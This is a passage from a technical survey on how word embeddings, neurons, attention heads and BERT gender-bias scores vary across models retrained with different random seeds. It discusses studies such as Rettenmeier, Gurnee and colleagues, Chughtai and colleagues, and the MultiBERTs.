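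Part of speech was one of the strongest predictors of stability. Numerals kept 47% of their neighbours on average, against 31% for verbs, 25% for prepositions and similar words, and 22% for punctuation marks. Embeddings from the same collection agreed much more than embeddings from different collections. Where a word first appeared in the training text also had some effect on word2vec. GloVe was the most stable method overall.

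These percentages average over pairs of embeddings that could also differ in text, method or number of dimensions, so they don't isolate the effect of a new seed. PPMI gives the same result every time under the same settings, yet even within one collection it was only about as stable as GloVe, so much of the disagreement probably came from changes other than the seed. The regression also explained only 30% of the variation in stability.

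Borah, Barman and Awekar (2021), in *Are Word Embedding Methods Stable and Should We Care About It?*, isolated the effect of the random seed more cleanly. They trained word2vec, GloVe and fastText with five seeds on each of four collections of 41 to 49 million tokens (Wikipedia, news, song lyrics and parliamentary proceedings). Between seeds, fastText kept around 90% of a word's nearest neighbours across different lengths of training, while word2vec and GloVe stayed below 60% even after 30 passes through the text. Adding dimensions made all three methods more stable, up to about 300. Widening the context window made little difference.

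fastText was the most stable method for 63% of the vocabulary, GloVe for 24% and word2vec for 13%. Longer training made word2vec more stable, but GloVe's stability peaked after about five passes through the text and then fell, so extra training doesn't reliably make runs more similar.

The evidence on the role of word frequency is mixed. Borah and colleagues found that typical stability rose with frequency, but it also varied widely among words of similar frequency, so a common word can still have an unstable neighbourhood. In Wendlandt and colleagues' regression, frequency alone explained less than 1% of the variation, and removing it from the full model made no measurable difference.

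### Small changes in angle, large changes in rank

A word's list of nearest neighbours can change a lot even when the vectors have barely moved. Rettenmeier (2020), in *Word Embeddings*, studied this by training more than 10,000 skip-gram, GloVe and fastText models on Wikipedia in seven languages, with at least 128 runs for each combination of algorithm, language and method of sampling the articles. The corpora ranged from 48 million tokens for Hindi to 4.5 billion for English.

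In two English skip-gram runs, eight of the ten nearest neighbours of "momentum" were the same. "Relativistic" dropped from tenth place to sixteenth because its cosine with "momentum" fell from 0.572 to 0.564. "Spin" dropped from twelfth to twenty-ninth as its cosine fell from 0.569 to 0.546. Dozens of words had nearly the same cosine, so a small change could reorder them.

Across many runs, the cosine between two given words roughly followed a bell curve around a fixed average. For "momentum" and "centripetal" the average was 0.587 with a standard deviation of 0.015, and for "momentum" and "vorticity" it was 0.584 with a standard deviation of 0.011. If the two cosines vary independently, as Rettenmeier's tests suggest, the order of these neighbours reverses in about 44% of runs. The cosines for "inertia" and "power" vary by similar amounts, but their averages, 0.650 and 0.383, are about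 20 standard deviations apart, so these two words would essentially never change places.

Rettenmeier then tested how well such gaps explain neighbour stability in general. He used the average cosines to predict how often each word would keep the same nearest neighbour, treating every cosine as if it varied by the same amount. The correlation between the predicted and measured values was at least 0.968 for every language and method. He concluded that neighbour overlap is practically independent of how far a word's embedding moves between runs.

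That conclusion is a bit too strong. The test shows that spacing explains most of the differences between words within one method and language. But it set the common amount of variation separately for each method, so it doesn't rule out using overlap to compare a noisy method with a less noisy one. It does give a reason to be careful with the part-of-speech results, since numerals may keep more neighbours because a wider gap separates their closest words from the rest.

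As an alternative, Rettenmeier compared the cosines themselves. The table converts his results for Polish into the typical (root-mean-square) difference in a word pair's cosine between two runs.

| Method | Same articles, same order | Same articles, shuffled | Articles resampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip-gram | 0.013 | 0.030 | 0.057 |
| GloVe | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.079 |
| fastText | 0.034 | 0.039 | 0.049 |

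Resampling draws articles at random with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all. For every method and language, it changed the geometry more than retraining on the same articles did. Shuffling more than doubled the differences between skip-gram runs but had no effect on GloVe, which shuffles its table of counts anyway.

Retraining on shuffled articles moved rare and common words by similar amounts. Resampling added further movement, and in skip-gram and GloVe it added more for rare words, whose vectors depend on fewer examples. This was not the case in fastText, where rare words share letter sequences with common ones. Frequency therefore seems to matter more for how well a corpus represents a word than for the effect of the seed.

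By this measure, fastText was the least stable method on a fixed corpus, although Borah and colleagues had found it the most stable by neighbour overlap. The two studies used different corpora and settings, but their different measures could also explain the conflict. Because fastText uses letter sequences, it may place variants of a word very close together and far from other words, so that the word's nearest neighbours stay the same even when its other cosines vary. Borah and colleagues' finding that fastText's overlap declined slightly as they counted more neighbours is consistent with this.

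If runs are noisy copies of one geometry, averaging them should reduce the noise. Rettenmeier used a Procrustes rotation to align pairs of runs and then averaged their vectors. The standard deviation of the cosines fell by a factor of 1.28 to 1.39, close to the 1.41 expected from averaging two independent measurements. The average cosine also rose, by up to 22%, so averaging somewhat distorted the geometry. Still, this result is better evidence than the CCA scores are that a rotation accounts for most of the mismatch between runs.

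### Why co-occurrence statistics produce parallel offsets

Two runs on the same text have the same word counts to learn from. The usual summary of those counts is pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often two words occur together than they would if they were independent:

PMI(i, j) = log [P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))]

*Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) credits Levy and Goldberg with showing in 2014 that word2vec is closely related to factoring a table of pointwise mutual information (PMI) values, which means finding vectors whose inner products approximate the table's entries. If the table itself contains the analogies, training runs with different seeds should recover them.

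Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, offer a theory of how it could. They describe each word by a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as feminine or royal, and assume that each attribute affects the word's company independently. Probabilities then multiply across attributes, and their logarithms add. With two attributes, gender g and royalty r, each equal to +1 or −1 and each value equally common, the PMI is

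PMI(i, j) = constant + a·gᵢgⱼ + b·rᵢrⱼ

where a and b measure how strongly each attribute affects which words occur together. Apart from the constant, these vectors reproduce the table exactly:

W(i) = (√a · gᵢ, √b · rᵢ)

The offsets from man to king and from woman to queen are both (0, 2√b). The same argument works for any number of attributes and any positive strengths, whether or not the attributes are evenly balanced.

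The theory predicts that two runs with different seeds would learn embeddings with the same parallel offsets, lengths and angles, provided that both fitted the table equally well and each had just enough dimensions for the attributes. The embeddings could still differ in orientation, but stretching one would change its inner products, because this factorisation uses the same vector for a word whether it is the target or the context.

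Word2vec and GloVe have separate target and context vectors, so any invertible linear map can be applied to one set and offset in the other without changing the loss. Training can narrow this freedom to rotations. Let V and U be the two tables of vectors, with one row per word. When gradient descent takes very small steps on a loss that depends only on the inner products VUᵀ, the matrix VᵀV − UᵀU never changes. If both tables start close to zero, this matrix stays close to zero, so the tables remain balanced. Two balanced solutions with the same inner products can differ only by a rotation, provided the vectors use all their dimensions. Real training takes larger steps, samples its examples and, in GloVe's case, adapts the step size for each parameter separately. The result therefore holds only roughly, but it is still a reason to expect runs to differ by a rotation.

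Real PMI tables are noisy, and Korchinski and colleagues show why broad relations should survive the noise. An attribute shared by a large vocabulary affects very many entries systematically, while independent errors mostly cancel. With d attributes and one word for each of the 2ᵈ combinations, the gaps between the strengths of the attribute directions grow roughly as 2ᵈ/d. The strength of the strongest direction in random noise grows only as 2σ√(2ᵈ), where σ is the typical error in an entry. For 20 attributes and σ = 1, the gaps are about 52,000 and the strongest noise direction is about 2,000. The closeness of two particular words depends on far fewer entries, so it lacks this protection from noise.

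One prediction is that word embeddings can capture an analogy without the counts for the pairs that illustrate it. Korchinski and colleagues took co-occurrence counts for 10,000 words from Wikipedia and removed the counts for pairs that expressed a relation, such as a masculine word and its feminine counterpart. Accuracy on the analogies barely fell, because the relation was still present in how those words occurred with the rest of the vocabulary.

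Korchinski and colleagues also found that analogies become less accurate when an embedding keeps so many dimensions that noise fills some of them. They write that Dhruva Karkada, one of the co-authors, had earlier shown with other colleagues that the strongest directions in a co-occurrence table already separate broad aspects of meaning. These results fit the pattern in GloVe, where 200 directions matched almost perfectly between runs and the rest did not.

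The fit is only suggestive, because the theory's noise is in the table. Two runs on the same corpus have the same table, with the same noise, so they would agree even on the noisy directions if both found the best solution. The differences between seeds must come from the random examples sampled during training, their order, and stopping before reaching an optimum. The theory's noise corresponds more directly to the variation from Rettenmeier's resampled articles. Korchinski and colleagues did not compare seeds, and their model leaves out words with several meanings, such as "bank".

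Rettenmeier tested whether longer training would eliminate the differences. More passes through the text and more random comparison words at first reduced the differences between skip-gram runs, by at most 26%. After that, the improvement stopped or partly reversed.

### What happens when another model uses the embeddings

Researchers often feed word embeddings into another model, which may or may not be sensitive to the differences between runs. Leszczynski, May and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Downstream Instability of Word Embeddings*, worked out the effect for linear regression. Suppose a regression learns to predict labels y from a table of embeddings X. Its predictions on the training words are

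X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy

Replacing X with XM, for any invertible M, leaves these predictions unchanged because M cancels. Two embeddings that differ only by a rotation or a stretch therefore give the same regression predictions. Any disagreement must come from differences that no linear map can remove, which also lower CCA.

Leszczynski and colleagues trained embeddings on copies of Wikipedia collected about a year apart, then trained separate models on each to classify the sentiment of sentences and to recognise names. They report that adding 1% more training data can change 15% of the predictions on a sentiment task. Doubling the memory for each word, through more dimensions or more precise numbers, reduced disagreement between the paired models' predictions by about 1.3 percentage points on average. Each pair of embeddings had the same seed, so these figures measure the effect of new text rather than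 the effect of retraining on the same text.

The experiment also complicates Rettenmeier's case against neighbour overlap. Across tasks and methods, low overlap predicted disagreement between the final models well, with rank correlations of 0.74 to 0.92. The correlations were only −0.40 to 0.56 for a measure based on differences in inner products, which is closely related to the one Rettenmeier preferred. This comparison was partly unfair because Leszczynski and colleagues did not adjust that measure for vector length and compared embeddings of very different sizes. Still, overlap evidently captures something relevant to later models, even if it is a poor guide to how far an individual word has moved.

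A later model can compensate for some of the instability if its training can adjust the embeddings. Wendlandt and colleagues trained a network to label parts of speech, starting from word2vec vectors trained with different seeds. The network reached 95.5% accuracy when training could change the vectors and 85.0% when they stayed fixed. Training generally moved the vectors of less stable words further.

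No such correction occurs when researchers draw conclusions directly from the embeddings. Borah and colleagues applied a standard bias test to three runs of each method. One version of the test measures how much more closely mathematics words are associated with male names, and arts words with female names, than the reverse. A score of zero means no difference. The scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.49 for word2vec, from 1.10 to 1.16 for GloVe and from 0.84 to 0.86 for fastText. The association had the same direction in every run, but the highest word2vec score was about twice the lowest. The choice of method changed the score more than the seed did.

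## Neurons and attention heads compared across retrained networks

Researchers would like to explain the parts of deep networks one at a time, chiefly neurons and the attention heads of transformers. Each neuron outputs a single number for a given input. Only a small share of neurons have close counterparts in a retrained network, and attention heads vary most in the middle layers. Groups of units tend to match better than single units.

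### Three ways to match units in image networks

The earliest experiments used image networks. Li and colleagues recorded the activations of every unit in their four classifiers on the same photographs, then compared units in the same layer of two networks. Their simplest method matched units one-to-one. They also matched each unit with its most correlated counterpart, allowing several units to share the same one. In the first layer, the correlations from this second method ranged from almost 1 down to about 0.3. The share of units with no counterpart correlated above 0.5 was 17% in the first layer, 37% in the second, 63% in the third, 92% in the fourth and 75% in the fifth.

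Some units had a good counterpart in the other network, but one-to-one matching paired them with a worse one. Li and colleagues suggest that networks may devote different numbers of units to the same content. If one network uses six units for faces and another uses five, one-to-one matching leaves one of the six with an almost unrelated partner.

Their one-to-many method allows for this by predicting each unit from a weighted sum of units in the other network. A penalty on the size of the weights pushes most of them to zero, leaving only the units most useful for the prediction. In the second layer, an average of 2.5 units out of 256 predicted a unit about as well as the whole layer did (an error of 0.392 against 0.372). In the first layer, 4.7 units out of 96 gave an error of 0.235, against 0.170 for the whole layer. The heaviest penalties gave errors of about 0.5 in every layer, probably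 the same as a map that predicts nothing.

This method failed in the third, fourth and fifth layers, where the error was between 0.43 and 0.49 even with no penalty. Li and colleagues could not say whether the networks differed there or the fitting had failed. Poor fitting probably explains at least part of the error, because a mild penalty reduced the third layer's error from 0.434 to 0.383, even though a map without a penalty can represent everything that a penalised map can.

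The many-to-many method links any two units, within or across networks, whose correlation exceeds a threshold, and divides the units into tightly linked groups. One group in the second layer contained four units from the first network and three from the second, all of which responded to green objects. Li and colleagues concluded that the networks share small subspaces (the sets of patterns that a group of units can produce as weighted sums) but not the individual units that span them. Their evidence is reasonably good in the first two layers but limited in higher layers.

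### A stricter test of shared subspaces

*Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2018) precisely defines a match between groups of units. Let z(v) be the list of a unit v's activations over all inputs. A set of units X in one network matches a set Y in another if every z(x) lies within a distance ε‖z(x)‖ of some weighted sum of the activation lists of units in Y, and the same holds with X and Y swapped. To find the largest match, the paper's algorithm starts with both whole layers and repeatedly deletes any unit that fails this test. The similarity score is the share of units left at the end.

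Researchers trained five copies of each of several image networks and averaged a similarity score over pairs of copies. The score was very low in most convolutional layers and almost zero in deep networks. It was higher in layers near the input and, in the more accurate networks, in layers near the output. Even in these layers, very few small groups of neurons matched on their own. The researchers attribute the agreement near the output to accurate networks having to produce similar answers.

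However, the test is strict. With ε = 0.3, the other network must account for at least 91% (1 − ε²) of a unit's squared activation, so two layers would score zero even if each unit were 80% predictable from the other layer. Deleting a unit that fails also leaves fewer units to predict the rest, which can cause more failures. Wang and colleagues ask whether their networks learned different representations or whether subspace matching is the wrong measure. Kornblith and colleagues later matched corresponding layers of retrained image networks almost perfectly with CKA, which favours high-variance directions, so the choice of measure seems to explain much of the earlier result.

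### Do networks share preferred axes?

Even if networks share subspaces but not units, the axes that the units define can affect accuracy. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, tested whether any rotation of the units would work as well, using an image network with 92% accuracy. They randomly rotated a layer's values just before the nonlinearity (the step that transforms each unit's value separately), froze the rotated layer and retrained the layers after it. When they did this to successive layers, accuracy fell about as far as when they replaced those layers with random, untrained weights.

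A later layer can't simply undo the rotation, because the nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately. ReLU, a common nonlinearity, replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If a 45-degree rotation first carries (1, −1) to (1.41, 0), ReLU changes nothing, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). The axes therefore affect what a network computes. The residual stream of a transformer has no such coordinate-by-coordinate step.

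Brown and colleagues, though, found no sign that separate runs learn the same axes. They widened a ResNet-20 by up to 32 times, and the correlation between matched units in separately trained networks hardly changed. At all but the narrowest widths, it was even lower than the correlation between matched units in two untrained networks. Earlier work had seemed to imply that wide networks learn the same units, because researchers can average the weights of two such networks with little loss of accuracy after reordering the units of one. Brown and colleagues found that averaging worked better in wider networks even without reordering, and even when the second network was random. They infer that wide networks tolerate noise well.

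Brown and colleagues copied the first two blocks of a trained network into a new one, froze them, and trained the rest from new starting weights. The axes then agreed much better, with correlations between matched units rising significantly in both a convolutional network and an image transformer.

### Universal neurons in GPT-2

A transformer's neurons sit in its feed-forward layers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the residual stream, applies a nonlinearity, and adds a fixed vector, scaled by the result, back to the stream. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) asked how many neurons reappear when only the random seed changes. They ran 100 million tokens of text through five retrained copies each of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium.

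For each neuron i in one model, they found the most correlated neuron in any layer of each of the other four models. A high correlation could arise by chance or from shared structure that has nothing to do with individual neurons, so they subtracted a baseline. To obtain it, they replaced each layer's neurons with random mixtures of them, which is roughly a random rotation, and found the best correlation again. The excess correlation of neuron i, averaged over the other models m, is

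ϱ(i) = average over m of [best correlation with a neuron in m − best correlation with a mixture in m]

Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron universal if this measure exceeds 0.5, a cut-off they admit is arbitrary. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) were universal. The share was 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT-2 small. A neuron with a close counterpart in one model usually had one in all the others.

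Most of the universal neurons had clear interpretations. The most common type responds to one word or part of a word and occurs mainly in the first two layers. Some of these respond to single letters, and 18 of the 26 letters had at least one such neuron. Other neurons respond to the previous token (for example, whether it contains a comma) or to the position in the text. Syntax neurons respond to features such as negation, plurals and verb forms, and semantic neurons respond to topics or contexts, such as places in Japan. Researchers also look for directions that represent several of these concepts, but a universal plural neuron does not necessarily carry everything that a model represents about plurality.

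Universal neurons are also inactive most of the time and occasionally very active, as one would expect of a neuron that detects one specific thing. The activations of other neurons usually roughly follow a bell curve, which a mixture of many unrelated features would produce.

Excess correlation compares individual neurons, so a neuron may score low either because the other model lacks its feature or because that model spreads the feature over several neurons, as the image networks did with green objects. Gurnee and colleagues take the low percentages as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for analysing most behaviour. They also suggest that universality may decline with model size, since GPT-2 small had the highest share of universal neurons. But Pythia-160M is close to GPT-2 small in size and had less than a third of its share, so size can't be the only factor.

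### When universal neurons appear and what they do

In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) measured excess correlation in the five GPT-2 small models a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through training, using 5 million tokens. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.74% to 5.56% and then 5.71%. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier 4.16%, partly because Nandan and colleagues applied the cut-off to each pair of models separately, while Gurnee and colleagues first averaged over four pairs. A cut-off of 0.4 roughly doubled the share and a cut-off of 0.6 roughly halved it, but the share still rose during training in both cases.

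Most of the universal neurons had therefore formed before the first measurement, and the study can't show how early. Over 80% of the neurons that were universal at one stage were still universal at the next. The figure was above 90% in the last two of the twelve layers and lower in layers near the middle.

Nandan and colleagues then ablated neurons by setting their outputs to zero and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Ablating the universal neurons changed the predictions substantially and raised the loss. Ablating those in the first layer had by far the largest effect, which makes sense if many of them identify particular words, because every later layer depends on this information.

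They also report that ablating all the non-universal neurons had a minimal effect. This result is less secure than the finding that universal neurons matter. It is surprising because non-universal neurons make up about 94% of the total, so it would imply that GPT-2 small performs almost as well without most of its feed-forward neurons. The ablation is worth repeating with random groups of neurons of equal size, and with each neuron set to its average value instead of zero.

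### Attention heads

An attention head computes a weight for how much each token draws on each earlier token. For a given prompt, these weights form a table with one row and one column per token. The tables from two models have the same rows and columns, so researchers can compare them without an alignment map. The linear changes to queries and keys that Yao and colleagues described also leave these tables unchanged.

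*Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, released in February 2026, used this to compare heads on a large scale. The researchers trained 26 kinds of GPT-style model, varying the number of layers (2, 4, 8 or 12), the number of heads, the optimiser and whether the model had feed-forward layers. They trained fifty seeds of each kind, except for the two twelve-layer kinds, which had five each. The stability of a head i comes from four steps:

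1. For each of 100 prompts, compute the cosine between head i's table and the table of a head j in the same layer of a second model.
2. Average this cosine over the prompts.
3. Keep the highest average among all the heads j.
4. Repeat for every other seed and average the results.

Heads in the middle layers were the least stable. In one eight-layer model, average stability was about 1.0 in the first layer and 0.70 in the fifth. The gap between the most and least stable layers was wider in deeper models, and in models with eight or twelve layers, the least stable layer was between 40% and 80% of the way through. Allowing matches across layers raised the scores only slightly, and most heads' best matches were still at a similar depth.

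Switching from the optimiser Adam to AdamW, which shrinks the weights a little at every step, also made heads clearly more stable in the deeper models and in all the models without feed-forward layers. The switch usually left predictive performance almost unchanged. The researchers had noticed that layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable, with correlations of −0.51 and −0.82 in the twelve-layer models. The correlations were much less consistent in the eight-layer models, ranging from −0.84 to −0.03.

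The stability scores are easy to overinterpret because unrelated heads can have similar attention tables. Suppose one head spreads its attention evenly over all tokens so far, while another attends only to the previous token. The first token can attend only to itself, so the two heads always agree there. The cosine between their tables is 0.68 for a five-token prompt, 0.42 for twenty tokens and 0.30 for fifty. A score of 0.70 is therefore weaker evidence of stability than it seems, especially for short prompts. The decline in similarity between unrelated heads may also partly explain why stability scores fall sharply as prompts get longer.

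The researchers found that, within a single model, heads in the early and late layers resemble one another more than middle-layer heads do. This also helps explain the high scores in early layers, since a head in a layer of near-duplicates is easy to match in another run. The lower scores in middle layers could therefore partly result from distinctive heads being harder to match, but such heads still often lack a close counterpart.

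The researchers also removed heads one at a time and found that the less stable heads became relatively more important in deeper layers. They describe the correlations within layers as small and noisy, so this result is tentative.

The researchers reported that the residual stream was consistently more stable than the heads that write to it. This is plausible because later layers read the sum of the heads' outputs, and different heads can produce similar sums. But they scored the residual stream with CKA and the heads with cosines, and the two scales are not comparable. The CKA scores may also partly reflect chance agreement, since the study used only 100 prompts. If each prompt supplied one 512-dimensional activation, ordinary linear CKA would give pure noise a score of about 0.84. The researchers used a nonlinear version, so that figure is only a guide.

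These results support the researchers' warning against trusting a circuit until it reappears in other seeds. The warning makes sense for circuits defined by particular heads, but it less clearly applies to the computation a circuit performs, since another run might carry out the same computation with different heads. For example, *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* reports that heads that attend to the previous token form at similar times but in different places in retrained copies of Pythia-14M. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) reports that the heads of a small language model had the same large-scale organisation in four seeds but differed in the details.

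### Strong and weak universality

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) calls these two possibilities strong and weak universality. Strong universality means that all models trained in similar ways learn the same features and circuits. Weak universality means that they follow the same underlying principles but implement them in somewhat arbitrary ways, with each model's features and circuits drawn from a common family.

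Chughtai and colleagues tested both claims on a task simple enough to understand completely. They trained small networks to take two elements of a mathematical group, a and b, and output their combination. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them into a third. The hours on a clock form a group under addition, where 9 + 5 gives 2. The 120 ways of rearranging five objects form another, called S5, in which combining two elements means doing one rearrangement after the other.

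The networks learned to replace each element g with a matrix ρ(g), chosen so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the elements. Such an assignment is called a representation of the group (a narrower meaning than usual in machine learning). The network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), computes their product ρ(ab), and gives each possible answer c the score

score(c) = trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹)

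where c⁻¹ is the element that undoes c, and the trace is the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal. The score is highest when c is the correct answer.

On the clock, each ρ(g) can be a rotation by 30k degrees per hour, for some whole number k. The score is then 2cos(30k(a + b − c)°). With k = 1, the correct answer to 9 + 5, 2 o'clock, scores 2, and 3 o'clock scores 1.73. With k = 5, 2 o'clock still scores 2, but 3 o'clock scores −1.73. A network with either value of k would always choose the right answer, but the internal geometry would differ, with 1 o'clock and 2 o'clock 30 degrees apart on a circle when k = 1 and 150 degrees apart when k = 5. No linear map carries one arrangement onto the other, because it would have to leave 12 o'clock and 3 o'clock where they are. That would fix every other point in the plane too, including hours that need to move, such as 1 o'clock.

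Chughtai and colleagues trained four seeds of two architectures on each of seven groups, and fifty seeds of one architecture on S5. All the networks they analysed used this algorithm, which supports weak universality. But seeds differed in which representations they learned and how many, which counts against strong universality. On S5, most networks learned two, usually the one-dimensional "sign" representation and the four-dimensional "standard" representation. Others learned more or different ones, but none of the fifty learned the six-dimensional one. Simpler representations tended to appear more often and earlier, so the choice was not completely random.

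Similarly, few individual neurons recur across copies of GPT-2, but the kinds of neuron and their rough locations recur much more reliably. In all five copies of GPT-2 medium, Gurnee and colleagues found that neurons that raise the probability of a related set of tokens become more common after the middle of the network. Close to the end, neurons that lower the probability of such a set largely replace them.

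### Why unstable units can coexist with stable directions

A concept direction is usually a weighted sum of many units, so it can remain when the individual units change. Suppose one network has a neuron that responds only to gender, while each neuron in a retrained network mixes equal amounts of k independent features, including gender. The gender neuron's correlation with any mixed neuron is at most 1/√k. With four features, that limit is 0.5, which is too low to pass the test for universal neurons after the baseline is subtracted. But if the mixing is a rotation, a weighted sum of the mixed neurons recovers gender exactly, and a linear probe would find it.

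In Chughtai and colleagues' main S5 network, 119 of the 128 neurons were used for a four-dimensional representation of the group, whose matrices have sixteen entries. The next layer used weighted sums of those neurons to compute ρ(ab), the matrix for the product ab. Another network that learned the same representation would have to encode the same sixteen numbers, up to a linear map, but it could distribute them across its neurons quite differently. The two networks would then look very different when compared neuron by neuron, even though their sixteen-dimensional subspaces matched.

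Some evidence suggests that language models behave this way. Nelson and colleagues, for example, aligned two copies of Pythia-160M considerably better with a rotation than with a reordering of the axes. Most GPT-2 neurons have bell-shaped activations, which also suggests that the neurons mix features, and researchers train sparse autoencoders largely in the hope of separating such mixtures. But the neurons could equally be unstable because the directions are unstable, so the neuron studies alone can't show that the directions are shared.

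In the group networks, directions can fail to correspond even when the algorithm is the same. The subspaces for two different representations are perpendicular across all inputs. If one network learned only the first and another learned only the second, no linear map could predict either network's features from the other's. Addition modulo 113, one of the tasks Chughtai and colleagues used, can be done with any of 56 rotation speeds, so training has many options. Language probably allows fewer, because a distinction such as singular versus plural affects predictions in so many contexts that a model can hardly do without it.

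## MultiBERTs: twenty-five retrainings of BERT

The MultiBERTs are 25 versions of the language model BERT, trained separately and differing only in their random seeds. Their gender bias scores vary considerably across seeds. Retraining may change how BERT represents gender, or the same representation may produce different scores on a bias test. We can't fully distinguish these explanations using the existing studies.

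### The release

BERT is a transformer from Google that learns mainly by predicting hidden words from the text on both sides. Researchers usually take a pretrained copy and fine-tune it, or train it further on a particular task. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) point out in *The MultiBERTs* that most published findings about BERT come from a single checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights). They therefore pretrained BERT 25 times on books and Wikipedia, each time with new starting weights and a new data order. Both changed in every run, so researchers can't use these models to separate their effects.

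Each model has 12 layers and 768-dimensional activations, and each run took about four and a half days on 16 Google TPU chips. The release also includes 28 checkpoints saved during training for each of five runs.

The copies perform about equally well on standard tests, but they agree less on unusual examples. Sellam and colleagues fine-tuned them to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Two models with different pretraining seeds gave the same answer on 90.1% of ordinary test examples, compared with 93.6% for two models fine-tuned from the same pretrained copy. On examples designed to mislead models that rely on shortcuts, agreement fell to 82% for models with different pretraining seeds and 88% for models from the same copy, and accuracy varied by nearly 20 percentage points depending on the pretraining seed.

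### The Multi-Bootstrap

A test of one checkpoint supports a claim about that checkpoint. A claim about BERT's training procedure concerns the average result over all the seeds that someone could have used. If L(s) is the expected score of the model from seed s, the quantity of interest is θ, the average of L(s) over all possible seeds. The natural estimate is the average measured score of the n available seeds:

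θ̂ = (1/n) Σ L̂(sⱼ)

This estimate is uncertain because both the seeds and the test items are limited samples. The Multi-Bootstrap, which Sellam and colleagues released with the models, accounts for both:

1. Draw 25 seeds at random from the 25 available, with replacement.
2. Draw a new set of test items in the same way.
3. Compute the average score of the drawn seeds on the drawn items.
4. Repeat many times (Sellam and colleagues used 1,000 rounds).

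The spread of the resulting averages approximates the uncertainty in θ̂ if there are enough seeds and items. If researchers have fine-tuned each pretrained model several times, they first average over its fine-tuned copies.

The method can also test whether a change to the models has an effect. If researchers apply the change to each of the 25 models, they use the same seeds and items for the changed and unchanged versions in each round. If they train a new set of models instead, they draw the new set's seeds separately. The p-value is the share of rounds in which the difference has the opposite sign from the predicted one.

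### Gender bias in 25 copies

Sellam and colleagues measured gender bias with Winogender, a set of 720 sentences built from templates about 60 occupations, with male, female or neutral pronouns. For each pretrained BERT, they kept the weights fixed and trained five small networks on its activations to work out whom each pronoun refers to. They then scored how strongly each occupation was associated with female or male pronouns, and correlated the 60 scores with US employment statistics. A high correlation means the system's associations follow the real gender balance of occupations.

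Averaged over the five networks for each BERT, the correlation had a mean of 0.45 and a spread of 0.11 across pretraining seeds. To estimate what the spread would be if the pretraining seed didn't matter, Sellam and colleagues repeatedly averaged the correlation over five networks drawn at random from the whole pool. These averages had a spread of only 0.05. Even allowing for rounding, these figures imply that the pretraining seed accounts for roughly two thirds or more of the variance between individual networks.

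They then trained 25 more networks for each of five pretraining seeds. Seed 0 had an average correlation of 0.368 and seed 1 had 0.571, a difference of 0.203 (p = 0.009). This comparison uses the same statistical method, but it applies only to these two checkpoints. Seed 1 also stood out from the other four, and if that was the reason for testing it, the p-value is too low. Five seeds form ten pairs, and a conservative correction for ten comparisons would raise the p-value to 0.09. The result for all 25 seeds doesn't have this problem.

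An attempt to reduce the bias shows why claims about a training procedure need many seeds. Sellam and colleagues trained each of the 25 models for another 50,000 steps on text in which they randomly swapped male and female pronouns. The average correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.26 (p = 0.001). But individual correlations ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 before the extra training and from 0.0 to 0.4 afterward, so comparing an original model with a further-trained model from another seed could have suggested that the swapping increased bias.

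The researchers also trained 25 models from scratch on the swapped text, which gave an average of 0.19. The difference from 0.26 had a p-value of 0.005 when they resampled only the seeds, 0.053 when they resampled only the occupations, and 0.132 when they resampled both. It remained unclear whether full retraining helped, even with 25 seeds per group, because there were only 60 occupations.

### Scores for 923 professions

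Tang and Jiang (2022), in *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models*, examined individual professions in the five runs with intermediate checkpoints. They gave BERT sentences such as "___ is a nurse" for 923 professions and divided the probability of "he" by the probability of "she". In a second version, they divided this ratio by the same ratio for a sentence with the profession hidden, to correct for a general preference for "he".

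Tang and Jiang averaged each profession's score over the eleven checkpoints from the second half of training, then correlated the averages between seeds. The correlations were around 0.60, and all were above 0.40. This is a fair amount of agreement, although Tang and Jiang call it weak. If each seed's scores were the sum of a part shared by all seeds and an independent part with the same variance in every seed, a correlation of 0.60 would mean that the shared part accounted for 60% of the variance.

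The bias scores also changed considerably during the second half of training, after the loss had levelled off. Scores for professions that appear often in books fluctuated about as much as scores for rare ones, and the model's confidence that the missing word was "he" or "she" had little effect on the fluctuation. Stopping training at a different point could therefore give a different bias score for the same seed.

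The ratio gives male-leaning professions far more influence on the correlations, because a profession with ten times the probability for "he" scores 10, while one with ten times the probability for "she" scores 0.1. Taking logarithms would treat the two directions equally. The correction for a general preference depends on a single sentence. Tang and Jiang found that this correction created large apparent differences between seeds, which mostly disappeared without it.

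### Three explanations for the differences

The logarithm of Tang and Jiang's ratio has a simple geometric meaning. BERT scores each candidate word with an inner product and a learned bias, so if f(x) is its final vector for the gap in sentence x, and g(y) is the vector for word y,

log [p(he | x) / p(she | x)] = f(x)·(g(he) − g(she)) + constant

Apart from the constant, this is the sentence's position along the offset from "she" to "he". Rotating the space doesn't change a model's predictions, so orientation alone can't explain why the seeds' scores differ.

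Bias scores could differ between runs because the gender direction itself differs, even after an alignment map has put the runs into common coordinates. The runs could also share a gender direction but place professions differently along it. A bias score can't distinguish these explanations. Suppose the gender direction in one run is (0, 1), with female as positive, and nurse is at (1, 0.5), which gives a score of 0.5. A second run would give a score of 0.8 if it had the same direction but placed nurse at (1, 0.8), or if it kept nurse at (1, 0.5) but its direction tilted to (0.3, 1).

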